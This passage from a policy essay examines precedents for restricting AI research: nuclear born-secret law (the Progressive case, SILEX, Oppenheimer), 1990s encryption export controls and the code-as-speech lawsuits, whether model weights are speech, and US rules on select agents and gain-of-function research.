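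Meanwhile, the secret was getting out in other ways. An important diagram had already appeared in the *Encyclopedia Americana*, and the government had declassified a revealing weapons report by mistake. DeVolpi and colleagues noticed that the government's public affidavits in the lawsuit confirmed that Morland was essentially right, which no outsider could otherwise have known. They complained in a letter to a senator. The Energy Department classified the letter, but a student newspaper in Berkeley printed it.

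The case collapsed because of Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who ran a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public information. The winner would be the first entrant whose design the department classified. Hansen put his own design in a letter to another senator, which the department also classified. A Madison newspaper published the letter on 16 September. The government then withdrew its suit, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November.

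The appeal court therefore never decided whether Congress can make an idea secret when a private person deduces it from public sources, or whether an injunction under the Act can meet the heavy burden the Supreme Court set in the Pentagon Papers case. It also didn't rule on the government's argument on appeal that the First Amendment doesn't protect technical information. It is also unclear whether prosecutors could have jailed Morland after publication. The Justice Department opened a criminal inquiry, and DeVolpi and colleagues believed they were among the suspects, but the department announced a year later that it would prosecute nobody.

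Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for later decisions on classification. Other judges may well find the opinion persuasive, but they don't have to follow it, because it is one trial judge's preliminary ruling.

### SILEX

Morland was describing a weapon that the government had already built, whereas SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers, was a new invention. The Australian company Silex Systems had been developing it since 1992, and in 1996 the American company USEC bought the rights to evaluate and develop it further. The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (June 2001) announced that the Secretary had classified parts of the privately generated work as Restricted Data. The notice is a few sentences long and doesn't specify which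 parts.

*DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (Secrecy News, 2001) called this a "highly unusual infringement on freedom of speech" and the first such use of the Act in over twenty years. Secrecy News later called the case unique, then corrected itself. Current and former classification officials at the department remembered at least one other laser-enrichment case, and thought the government had also classified some of KMS Fusion's laser-fusion work in the early 1970s. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission published a notice telling "any person" who demonstrated a new way of separating isotopes to report it and receive instructions on secrecy.

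Unlike Morland, a company whose work is classified has reasons to cooperate. It needs licences and customers, and secrecy protects its work from competitors as well as spies. Classification didn't end SILEX, and General Electric's nuclear business later licensed the process. This may be the more realistic precedent for AI companies, which already keep their best methods secret. An employee who wanted to publish her part of the work would be in a much weaker position, since neither her employer nor the government would support her.

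### The Oppenheimer hearing

The Act also bars anyone without a clearance from access to Restricted Data. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, lost his clearance in 1954.

Oppenheimer had also chaired the commission's General Advisory Committee, which advised in October 1949 against building the hydrogen bomb. The public couldn't read its report until 1974. In December 1953 the commission suspended his clearance and sent him a list of charges. Most concerned his Communist friends and relatives, many of whom the government had known about when it hired him. The list also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

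A three-member board held a closed hearing on Oppenheimer's clearance in the spring of 1954. Its members had read FBI files that his lawyers weren't allowed to see. The FBI was also tapping his telephone and passing on what he discussed with his lawyers. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed four to one in June, the day before his consulting contract ran out. Henry Smyth, the only scientist among the commissioners, dissented.

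Nobody charged Oppenheimer with a crime, and he kept his post at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. But he could no longer advise the government on the weapons he had helped create, and other scientists could see that they might be treated the same way if they gave unwelcome advice. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the commission had broken its own rules. She did not rule on whether he should have had a clearance.

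The security case for clearances is still strong. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. But the clearance system, which was meant to catch people like Fuchs, also let officials remove an adviser they disagreed with, largely on evidence he couldn't examine.

### Did officials propose this for AI?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has claimed that the Biden administration considered treating AI the same way. In December 2024 he told the journalist Bari Weiss on her podcast about meetings with officials that spring. He said he had objected that AI could not be restricted because its mathematics was taught everywhere. By his account, the officials answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and would do the same to the mathematics behind AI if necessary.

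Andreessen named none of the officials and gave no record of the conversation. He also invests in AI start-ups, which such a policy would hurt, and by then he had backed Donald Trump. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former special adviser on AI, discussed Andreessen's complaints with the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025. He said he had met Andreessen once and that they had talked about start-ups and competition, and he defended the administration's record on both. His account doesn't settle whether anyone made the remark about mathematics. The administration's published policy conflicts with the remark, since its telecommunications agency advised against restricting open weights in July 2024. Somebody may well have said something like it in an argument, but little evidence suggests that it was a plan.

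The history Andreessen attributes to the officials is half right. Bomb design and uranium enrichment became secret, but much of nuclear physics did not. Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* describes how a committee of Manhattan Project scientists began sorting subjects for release in November 1945, three months after Hiroshima. Officials also couldn't have classified private AI research without a new statute from Congress.

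### What a born-secret law for AI would need

If Congress wrote a born-secret law for AI, it would first have to define what the law covers. "All data concerning the design, manufacture or use of advanced AI" would include university textbooks and probably students' homework. The law could instead cover research on models above a certain capability or amount of computing power. But a researcher often can't tell in advance how much a new training method will improve a model, so her paper might be illegal to share before anyone, including her, knew it was important.

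Model weights and an AI model's output would each need their own clause, though nuclear law may already cover some of the output. If a chatbot combined public sources into a working bomb design, the text would arguably be Restricted Data, as Morland's article was.

A narrower law could use a test from the wartime bomb project. When the project's scientists prepared its first public history, one ground for releasing a fact was that about 15 competent scientists in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover it within a year. Most published AI methods would easily meet that test. A company's techniques for keeping a training run stable across tens of thousands of chips might not, because no college could afford the experiment. A law limited to such techniques would be far easier to defend than one about "AI mathematics".

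Congress would also have to choose an agency. The Energy Department has classification staff, cleared laboratories and large computers, but it doesn't regulate AI companies. The Commerce Department knows the companies through export controls but has less experience with secrecy. Gladstone's proposed Frontier AI Systems Administration would have to hire its experts from the AI laboratories it regulated. Any agency would have a large volume of research to review. In 1947, about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed some 1,200 nuclear documents, according to Quist. NeurIPS, a single AI conference, received more than 20,000 submissions in 2025.

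Most published research could not be recalled. *Scientific American* could burn its 3,000 copies, but nobody can collect every download of a paper that students in Beijing and Paris have been using for years. Congress would presumably exempt what was already public, as the Energy Department largely does when it considers reclassifying nuclear information. Even then, someone could run into Morland's problem by combining exempted papers into a new result that was secret. As in Hansen's case, officials would also show rivals which papers to read by ordering their removal. A publisher might have a better chance in court than Morland did, because judges have since held that computer code can be speech.

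A born-secret law would be hardest to apply to people who already know the methods. Manhattan Project scientists knew they were joining a secret programme, while AI researchers have mostly trained openly and changed employers freely. The law would have to control whom they talk to. A researcher who changed companies could commit a crime by explaining her old work to an uncleared colleague. Many of her colleagues would be foreign citizens, and some might never get a clearance. If Congress also copied the rule against exchanging Restricted Data with other nations, Google DeepMind might need an agreement between the US and British governments before its engineers in London could discuss a training run with those in California.

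How much of this harm a country should accept depends partly on how soon it expects the danger. The scientists on the 1945 committee saw good reasons to closely control much scientific information if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought such control "would weaken us disastrously for the future", perhaps twenty years on. People who expect superintelligence before 2030 can reasonably cite this advice in favor of close control, while those who expect AI to develop over decades can cite it against.

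## Cryptography: software controlled as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Congress never made new work on encryption automatically secret, as it had done with nuclear bomb design, so officials who wanted to slow its spread had to use laws written for other purposes, mainly the rules on exporting arms. By the 1990s encryption was mostly software, which civilians wrote and anyone could copy, so it is a closer precedent for AI than uranium is.

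### How a program became a munition

When the US government put cryptographic equipment on the Munitions List in the 1950s, alongside tanks and missiles, few people outside armies, spy agencies and embassies used it. By the 1970s banks needed encryption to protect wire transfers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met send each other secret messages. Encryption still stayed on the list, and exporting it required a license from the State Department.

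As under the deemed-export rule, "export" could include teaching, so a professor who explained a new cipher to foreign students at an American university might need a licence. The rules exempted information already in the public domain, but a researcher couldn't easily tell how to put new work there without first exporting it.

The Commerce Department took over regulation of most civilian encryption in late 1996. *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), an opinion from the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, describes the department's rules for the internet. Posting encryption source code online counted as an export unless the programmer took precautions to keep foreigners from downloading it. Exemptions for publication, teaching and fundamental research applied to other software but not to encryption. A printed book containing the same code needed no licence.

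The government controlled encryption because American intelligence depended on reading foreign messages. Encryption could protect credit card numbers, but it could also hide the communications of foreign militaries, terrorists and drug smugglers, as a State Department official told the court.

### From a warning letter to a grand jury

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, warning that members who published work on cryptography, or presented it at a forthcoming conference, might be breaking the arms-export rules. Meyer signed as an ordinary member and didn't mention that he worked for the NSA, which said it hadn't asked him to write. Although the letter had no legal force, it changed what two universities did. Hellman went ahead with the conference, but on the advice of Stanford's lawyer he read out two students'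 papers himself while they stood beside him. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology temporarily stopped mailing out a paper on RSA, the first practical public-key system.

The following year the government turned to the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. If a defence agency decides that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Act requires the patent office to withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if the inventor never took government money. The order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who discloses the work can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. Inventors can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation.

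In spring 1978 the office sent secrecy orders to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device, and to four Seattle inventors of a voice scrambler, including Carl Nicolai. Davida and Nicolai complained publicly. The government lifted Davida's order within about two months and Nicolai's that autumn. Many other orders have lasted much longer, and roughly 6,000 were in force at the end of the 2022 fiscal year. The Act would probably cover little AI research, because it depends on someone filing a patent application, and AI companies can keep their training methods as trade secrets instead.

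The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried to settle the dispute. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education proposed that researchers voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication, though they could ignore its objections. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers sent papers, and the agency rarely asked for changes. The arrangement could only work with people who wanted to cooperate.

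Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and anti-nuclear activist in Colorado, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991 because he feared that Congress would soon require companies to give the government access to encrypted messages. Other people put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. In 1993 customs agents began investigating whether he had exported a munition without a licence, and a federal grand jury in California heard evidence. In 1995 MIT's press published PGP's source code as a book, which could legally be exported. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him, so no court decided whether he had exported anything.

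An investigation can do serious damage without a conviction. Zimmermann spent nearly three years facing a possible prison sentence. The Ninth Circuit found ample evidence that others in cryptography had begun censoring themselves. It cited a National Research Council report in which software vendors said they had a strong incentive not to criticise export controls publicly, because the officials who administered the controls would decide on their licences.

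The first big relaxation came in late 1996, when President Clinton moved most civilian encryption from the Munitions List to Commerce Department control. Companies, which had generally been limited to exporting products with 40-bit keys, could now export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as much work to break as a 40-bit one. But 56-bit keys were still too weak for many buyers. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies sell retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. Programmers could post open-source encryption code if they notified the government.

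### When source code is speech

Four lawsuits tested whether publishing a program is speech. Lawyers still cite all four in arguments about AI, often claiming that the courts decided more than they actually did.

The State Department told the engineer Philip Karn that he could export a cryptography textbook with source code printed in it, but that a floppy disk with the same code was a munition under the arms rules. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a trial judge in Washington assumed the code was speech but ruled for the government because it was regulating what the code could do rather than any idea in it. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 because the Commerce Department had taken over encryption, and neither court issued a final ruling on the free-speech claim.

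Daniel Bernstein did better, at least for a while. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, partly as a protest. Its source code took up less than four printed pages. The arms rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint, and Snuffle showed how to build encryption from a hash function. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code, an explanation in English and his academic paper, though it withdrew its claim over the paper after he sued. He also had to register as an arms dealer, according to *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that supported his lawsuit.

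In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that programmers write source code for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code could also control a computer directly. The court answered that source code must be translated into object code before a computer can run it, and that speech doesn't lose protection just because it also has a function. Judge Nelson objected in dissent that most people who download an encryption program want to encrypt messages, not to read its code.

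The majority held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy interests. They had 90 days to decide, but there was no deadline if they referred the application to the President. Applicants couldn't challenge a refusal in court.

The ruling was narrower than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. The panel declined to say whether object code was speech, and the government hadn't argued that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger the country, as it probably would argue about a dangerous AI model. The ruling lost its legal force within five months, when the Ninth Circuit ordered a larger panel to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). That rehearing never produced a decision. The case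 went back to the trial court, where the judge dismissed it in 2003 after government lawyers said they didn't plan to enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work. Rozenshtein (2024) incorrectly writes in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the State Department settled.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted his website to include encryption programs from his course on computers and the law. The government let him export the printed textbook but required a licence for the programs. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export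 rules were constitutional. Its ruling on source code still binds federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows how much a program's function can reduce its protection as speech. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down. It applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a restriction can survive if it serves a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary.

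A newer decision could narrow the protection further. Defense Distributed publishes files that let people 3D-print guns, and New Jersey made it a crime to send such files to residents who aren't licensed gun manufacturers. In February, the Third Circuit held in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) that "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use" falls outside the First Amendment. It upheld the dismissal of the lawsuit because the company hadn't explained what its various files expressed. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the docket of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), and the petition was still pending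 in early December.

### Research papers and training code

An AI research paper has the strongest protection. The State Department gave up its claim over Bernstein's paper, and a paper can't be run on a computer as software can. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, so the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They reach this conclusion even though they favour restricting dangerous AI. The government would find such a threat very hard to show for most papers, since a reader would still need chips, data and months of work to do any harm.

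Training code resembles the code Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish. Engineers write it in languages such as Python, discuss it and teach it to students. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects it, though perhaps less strongly when a company writes it for a product. A licence requirement for posting training code would have to pass at least the intermediate test from *Corley*. A judge would also consider what the code can do by itself. The DVD-unlocking program in *Corley* worked as soon as someone ran it, whereas training code produces nothing dangerous without a great deal of computing power.

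### Are model weights speech?

No court has decided whether model weights are speech. The Commerce Department's short-lived control on weights in 2025 did not cover open-weight models, and controlling those would have raised the question most directly.

The lawyer Michel Paradis makes the best case for protection in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He argues that weights are data, not instructions, and that a language model's data represent an enormous collection of human speech. Developers choose which texts to include and how much to emphasize each one, which is the kind of editorial judgment the Supreme Court protected in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC. Nobody can read the weights, but Paradis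 argues that this doesn't matter because nobody can read the raw data of a digital photograph either. He concludes that a law aimed at language models should face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a narrowly drawn rule.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, makes the best case against treating model weights as speech. He argues that people use source code to explain ideas, but even a skilled engineer can't learn much from looking at billions of parameters. Companies distribute weights so that computers can run them. He borrows an objection that the legal scholar Orin Kerr made to *Junger*. Kerr argued that handing someone a padlock is an excellent way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. If it did, almost any object or action would count as speech about itself.

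Recent scholarship tends to agree with Rozenshtein. Mark and Scher compare weights with object code. They overstate the precedent when they write that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code, because the court only declined to decide the question. In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) also argue that sharing weights is conduct rather than speech, because people don't use weights to communicate. On the other side, EFF responded to the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic by arguing that limits on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concerns as the old limits on encryption. *The Once and Future Fable 5*, a commentary on those restrictions, notes that some people now want courts to treat models themselves as speech, and replies that governments already regulate many kinds of speech.

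Paradis is right that being unreadable can't be enough to disqualify a file. But his photograph comparison is imperfect, because decoding a photograph gives everyone the same picture, while a model gives each user something different and can also write software or operate a computer. His point about editorial judgment is strongest against a law that punishes a model's political slant. A law that applied only to models above some level of hacking ability would target what the models do, and a court that accepted his whole argument might still apply the weaker test from *Corley*.

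Whether the First Amendment protects publishing weights may also depend on who publishes them and why. Under the Third Circuit's approach, a company that posts a commercial model and says only that customers can run it might have no First Amendment claim. A university group that releases a small model so other scientists can check its paper and study how the model works has a much stronger claim. Rozenshtein himself accepts that someone might publish weights to protest AI regulation, which would count as expression, though the government could still win under the intermediate test.

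### Access to a hosted model

Someone who uses a model on its developer's servers receives answers, usually in ordinary language, so the free-speech argument is about text rather than code. Lyons's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026) and TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) both argue that many chatbot answers are protected speech. The first court to face the question said it was "not prepared" to hold that a language model's output is speech, and the case settled.

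Mark and Scher doubt that a model could have speech rights, but think a person who uses one to write something keeps her own. On that view, a government that cut off a chatbot would be restricting its users' speech, much as it would by banning word processors. The argument is weaker when the model acts as an agent, for example by breaking into a computer system, because hacking isn't protected speech even when a person types every command.

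One argument against protecting weights, which Rozenshtein makes, is that most users don't need them because they can use a model through the cloud. But in June 2026 Anthropic shut down its newest models altogether to comply with the government's restrictions. If the government can also cut off hosted access, users have a stronger argument that they need downloadable models.

A licensing system for AI could probably avoid some of the faults the panel found in *Bernstein*. Supreme Court precedent requires a licensing scheme for speech to have a short, fixed deadline and prompt review by a court. In some cases the government must itself go to court to prove that the restriction is justified. Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept licensing for the release of weights and for hosted access if the scheme had adequate safeguards. They are less sure that an agency could work fast enough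 to keep up with AI. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), a page introducing the same research, describes the analysis as a starting point for future work, so legislators shouldn't treat it as settled law.

### Why the controls failed, and whether AI controls would

The controls failed partly because foreigners could write encryption software themselves. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted more than 800 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. Even PGP had adopted a cipher designed in Zurich. American licensing rules could keep an American company from competing for a sale to a German bank, which was still free to buy a Swiss product.

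Frontier models are much harder to reproduce than a program like Snuffle because of the chips needed to train them. A control can therefore work until rivals catch up with the leading company, or until someone steals or publishes the weights. Rivals may catch up soon. EFF, which has long opposed export controls on software, argues that they are already closing the gap with Anthropic's Mythos models. Just Security says China's progress with open-weight models has exposed the limits of a strategy based on controlling key technologies. Once a foreign company has published a comparable model, an American licence requirement does little more than the 40-bit limit did in the 1990s.

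Commercial demand was probably the most important cause. Online shopping needed strong encryption, but American software companies were selling foreign customers deliberately weakened versions of their products. In 1995 a French student used borrowed computers to break the 40-bit encryption in Netscape's browser in eight days. The weak versions also created risks in the United States. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old "export-grade" keys, and that attackers could trick some browsers into using them.

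Demand for AI is at least as strong, but the industry is more divided. In an August letter, Microsoft (2026) argued that American leadership in AI depends on a strong open ecosystem, including open-weight models. But a company that sells only hosted access might gain customers if the government banned open weights, so legislators who want to restrict them may find corporate allies that the NSA lacked in the 1990s. Such a company would have much more reason to oppose a rule that kept foreigners off its servers.

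Litigation did less to end the encryption controls than people often claim. When the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, *Junger* was still undecided and the Ninth Circuit had withdrawn its ruling for Bernstein. The lawsuits probably added pressure, because officials risked losing the rehearing. For AI, a lawsuit would have the best chance if the government tried to license papers or training code, and a much worse chance if it tried to license model weights. A long wait would also hurt an AI developer more than it hurt Bernstein, whose case lasted from 1995 to 2003, because a model held back for eight years would probably be obsolete.

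## Pathogen research under bioterrorism law

The American rules on dangerous pathogens are the closest precedent for bringing civilian science under counterterrorism law. The encryption rules mostly restricted where a program could go, but the pathogen rules also restrict who may work in the laboratory. A scientist who breaks them can go to prison even if they didn't hurt anyone or mean to.

### The select-agent rules

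In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with white-supremacist links, bought three vials of plague bacteria by mail. Having them wasn't a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud for how he ordered them. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* recounts that in 1996 Congress told the health department to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. A laboratory that already had anthrax could still keep it without telling anyone.

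In autumn 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and five people died. That October, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which regulated possession of the listed "select agents" for the first time, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*. The Act also created a broader offence, now in the U.S. Code. Anyone who knowingly has a biological agent of a type or in a quantity not reasonably justified by a "prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purpose" can get up to ten years in prison, even if prosecutors don't prove that the person planned an attack.

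The Act also barred "restricted persons" from having select agents at all, again with a penalty of up to ten years in prison. The U.S. Code now lists nine classes of restricted person, and only two concern terrorism: members and agents of terrorist organisations, and nationals or agents of countries that, according to the State Department, have repeatedly supported terrorism. The others are people under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, people convicted of one, fugitives, unlawful drug users, people in the country illegally, people with a dishonourable discharge, and people who have been committed to a mental institution. The list closely resembles the list of people barred from owning a gun.

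An Iranian researcher on a work visa would therefore commit a crime by keeping a vial that a colleague with a green card may legally keep. The deemed-export rule would let her employer apply for a licence, but the bioterrorism law makes an exception only for authorised government activity.

The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 added a requirement that laboratories register their select agents with the government. Possessing them unregistered carries up to five years in prison. Anyone who will have access to the agents also needs an FBI security risk assessment. The applicant submits a form and fingerprints, the FBI checks them against criminal, immigration and intelligence databases, and the health or agriculture department decides whether to grant approval. Approval lasts at most three years. Officials must refuse a restricted person, and may refuse someone whom an agency reasonably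 suspects of a terrorism offence or of working for a foreign power. A refused applicant can appeal in writing and then go to court, but officials may rely on evidence that the applicant never sees.

The university lawyer Jamie Lewis Keith objected that some of the new laws substituted law enforcement's judgment for that of universities on core academic matters. The rules have also contained drafting mistakes. After a 2004 amendment, the statute cited the wrong sections of the regulations, and in 2018 a federal judge in Georgia therefore dismissed a charge of possessing unregistered ricin. Congress corrected the reference in 2019.

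### Butler, Kurtz and Hatfill

Tom Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, was one of the first people charged under the new law. According to Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?*, he had saved anthrax samples he should have destroyed. He avoided prison through a community service programme, but the resulting record could ruin his hopes of a military career.

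In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague specialist at Texas Tech University who had also helped to develop oral rehydration treatment for cholera, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. About 60 FBI agents went to Lubbock. After long questioning, Butler signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed the vials. He later withdrew it, saying that agents had misled him. Nobody has established what happened to the vials.

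Prosecutors eventually charged him with 69 counts. In December 2003 a jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI and of smuggling plague into the country, but convicted him on 47 others. Forty-four concerned money, mainly payments from drug companies for clinical trials that he had kept from the university. The other three concerned one package of plague samples that he had sent to Tanzania without an export licence and had labelled as laboratory materials. The judge sentenced him to two years, well below the guidelines, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2005.

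It was reasonable for the FBI to react strongly to missing vials of plague bacteria, and a jury heard the evidence about the money. But without the missing vials, the university would probably have handled the payments as an employment dispute. In August 2003 the presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine warned the Attorney General that the case could discourage other scientists from doing research the country needed for its defence. Scientists could also conclude that reporting a loss is dangerous, which would harm security because the government relies on such reports.

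Steven Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, used biology in exhibitions about genetically modified food and germ warfare. In May 2004 his wife died of heart failure in her sleep. He called emergency services, and the responders noticed his laboratory equipment and alerted the FBI. Agents held him for 22 hours and searched his house in protective suits. The bacteria they found were strains that schools use for teaching, and health officials soon concluded that the house was safe.

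A grand jury then considered charges under the biological weapons law but instead indicted Kurtz for mail and wire fraud. It also indicted Robert Ferrell, a geneticist in Pittsburgh who had ordered $256 worth of bacteria for Kurtz from a supplier that did not allow customers to pass them on. Each faced up to 20 years in prison. Ferrell, who was seriously ill, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and paid a $500 fine. In April 2008 a judge dismissed the indictment against Kurtz because its allegations, even if true, did not describe a crime.

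The law's protection for peaceful purposes may have helped Kurtz avoid a weapons charge, but prosecutors still charged him under another statute. He was also an outsider to biology, and a university biologist with the same bacteria would have attracted no attention.

In August 2002, Attorney General John Ashcroft publicly called Steven Hatfill, a doctor who had worked at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, a "person of interest" in the anthrax letters. Hatfill was never charged, and because the phrase has no legal definition, he had no procedure for contesting it. Agents searched his flat in front of television crews and followed him so closely that one of their cars ran over his foot. Louisiana State University dismissed him after the Justice Department told it not to use him on work the department funded.

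Hatfill sued the government for leaking information about him. In June 2008 it settled for about $5.8 million without admitting liability, and in August it formally cleared him. By then the FBI had shifted its investigation to Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at Fort Detrick, who killed himself in July before prosecutors could charge him. The Justice Department concluded that Ivins had acted alone, but a National Research Council review found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the spores came from.

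If the Justice Department was right that Bruce Ivins carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, the attacker was a trusted insider, which is a strong argument for checking the people who handle pathogens. The case also suggests that the checks at the time were inadequate, because Ivins kept his access for years after the attacks and a panel of psychiatrists later found that his history should have disqualified him. Since 2012, laboratories with the most dangerous agents have also had to assess their staff's suitability and keep monitoring them.

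### What the rules did to research

The best-known measurement is *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, by Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010). It compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the two laws. The control was papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that isn't a select agent.

Much of the evidence suggests that the laws did not crush the field. More papers appeared each year after 2002, more people wrote them, and more institutions worked together. American scientists collaborated more with foreign scientists on Ebola, but less on anthrax work that didn't need live, virulent bacteria. Authors also left the select-agent field faster than before, while those studying *Klebsiella* did not leave their field faster. The largest effect was on cost. The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports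 that the average number of anthrax papers per $1 million of funding fell from 17 to 3. Across the two pathogens, the cost per paper rose roughly two- to fivefold, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism*.

It is hard to say how much of this increase the laws caused. Federal money for biodefence rose from tens of millions of dollars to well over a billion within about two years, and a field that gets so much money so quickly will probably publish less per dollar whatever the rules are. Some of the money also went into buildings and vaccines, which produce few papers at first. *Klebsiella* research had no such surge in funding, so the control can't separate the effect of the laws from that of the money. The study does show that a government can expand a field while restricting it, if it is willing to pay, but the study can't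 measure the experiments that people decided not to do. Casadevall and Relman, whose argument *Pathogen Security* summarises, worried that the rules could hold back work on countermeasures and so leave society more vulnerable.

### The H5N1 papers

The 2001 and 2002 laws did not restrict publication. In 2011 two groups with US government funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, found ways to make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed between people. The researchers argued that knowing the mutations would help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in the wild. Critics thought that the papers would show terrorists how to make the virus, or that it might escape from a laboratory.

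In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a US advisory panel, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers without the methods and the details of the mutations. The recommendation wasn't binding. Officials couldn't find a workable way to give the missing details only to scientists who needed them, and a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured full publication. In March the board reviewed revised versions, approving Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both papers came out in full by the end of June 2012. Flu researchers had meanwhile voluntarily paused such experiments, and the pause ended up lasting a year.

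The Dutch government went further than the Americans. It told Fouchier that sending his paper to *Science*, an American journal, would be an export of dual-use technology under European Union law, so he needed a licence. He first said he would publish without one, although he could have gone to prison for it. He then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April 2012.

Fouchier's employer, Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the licence requirement in court. European export law exempts basic scientific research and information in the public domain, but in September 2013 a court in Haarlem held that neither exemption applied, because Fouchier had a practical aim and his paper contained methods that weren't yet public. On this reading, the public-domain exemption is of little use to anyone with a new result. In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set the judgment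 aside on procedural grounds, because Erasmus already had its licence and no longer had a sufficient interest in the case. The appeals court did not decide whether a scientist needs a licence to publish. An AI laboratory in Europe would face the same uncertainty if its research concerned a technology on the control list.

### Gain-of-function research since 2025

Experiments like these are gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism new abilities, such as spreading more easily. The United States paused funding for some of this work from 2014 to 2017, then funded it case by case after a special review. Debate over this research became much more bitter after Covid-19, which some people blame on a laboratory in Wuhan.

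On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), that directed agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It also directed them to end such funding in countries of concern, such as China, and gave officials 120 days to write a permanent policy. Two days later the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, stopped accepting applications for such work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute, reports that the agencies paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

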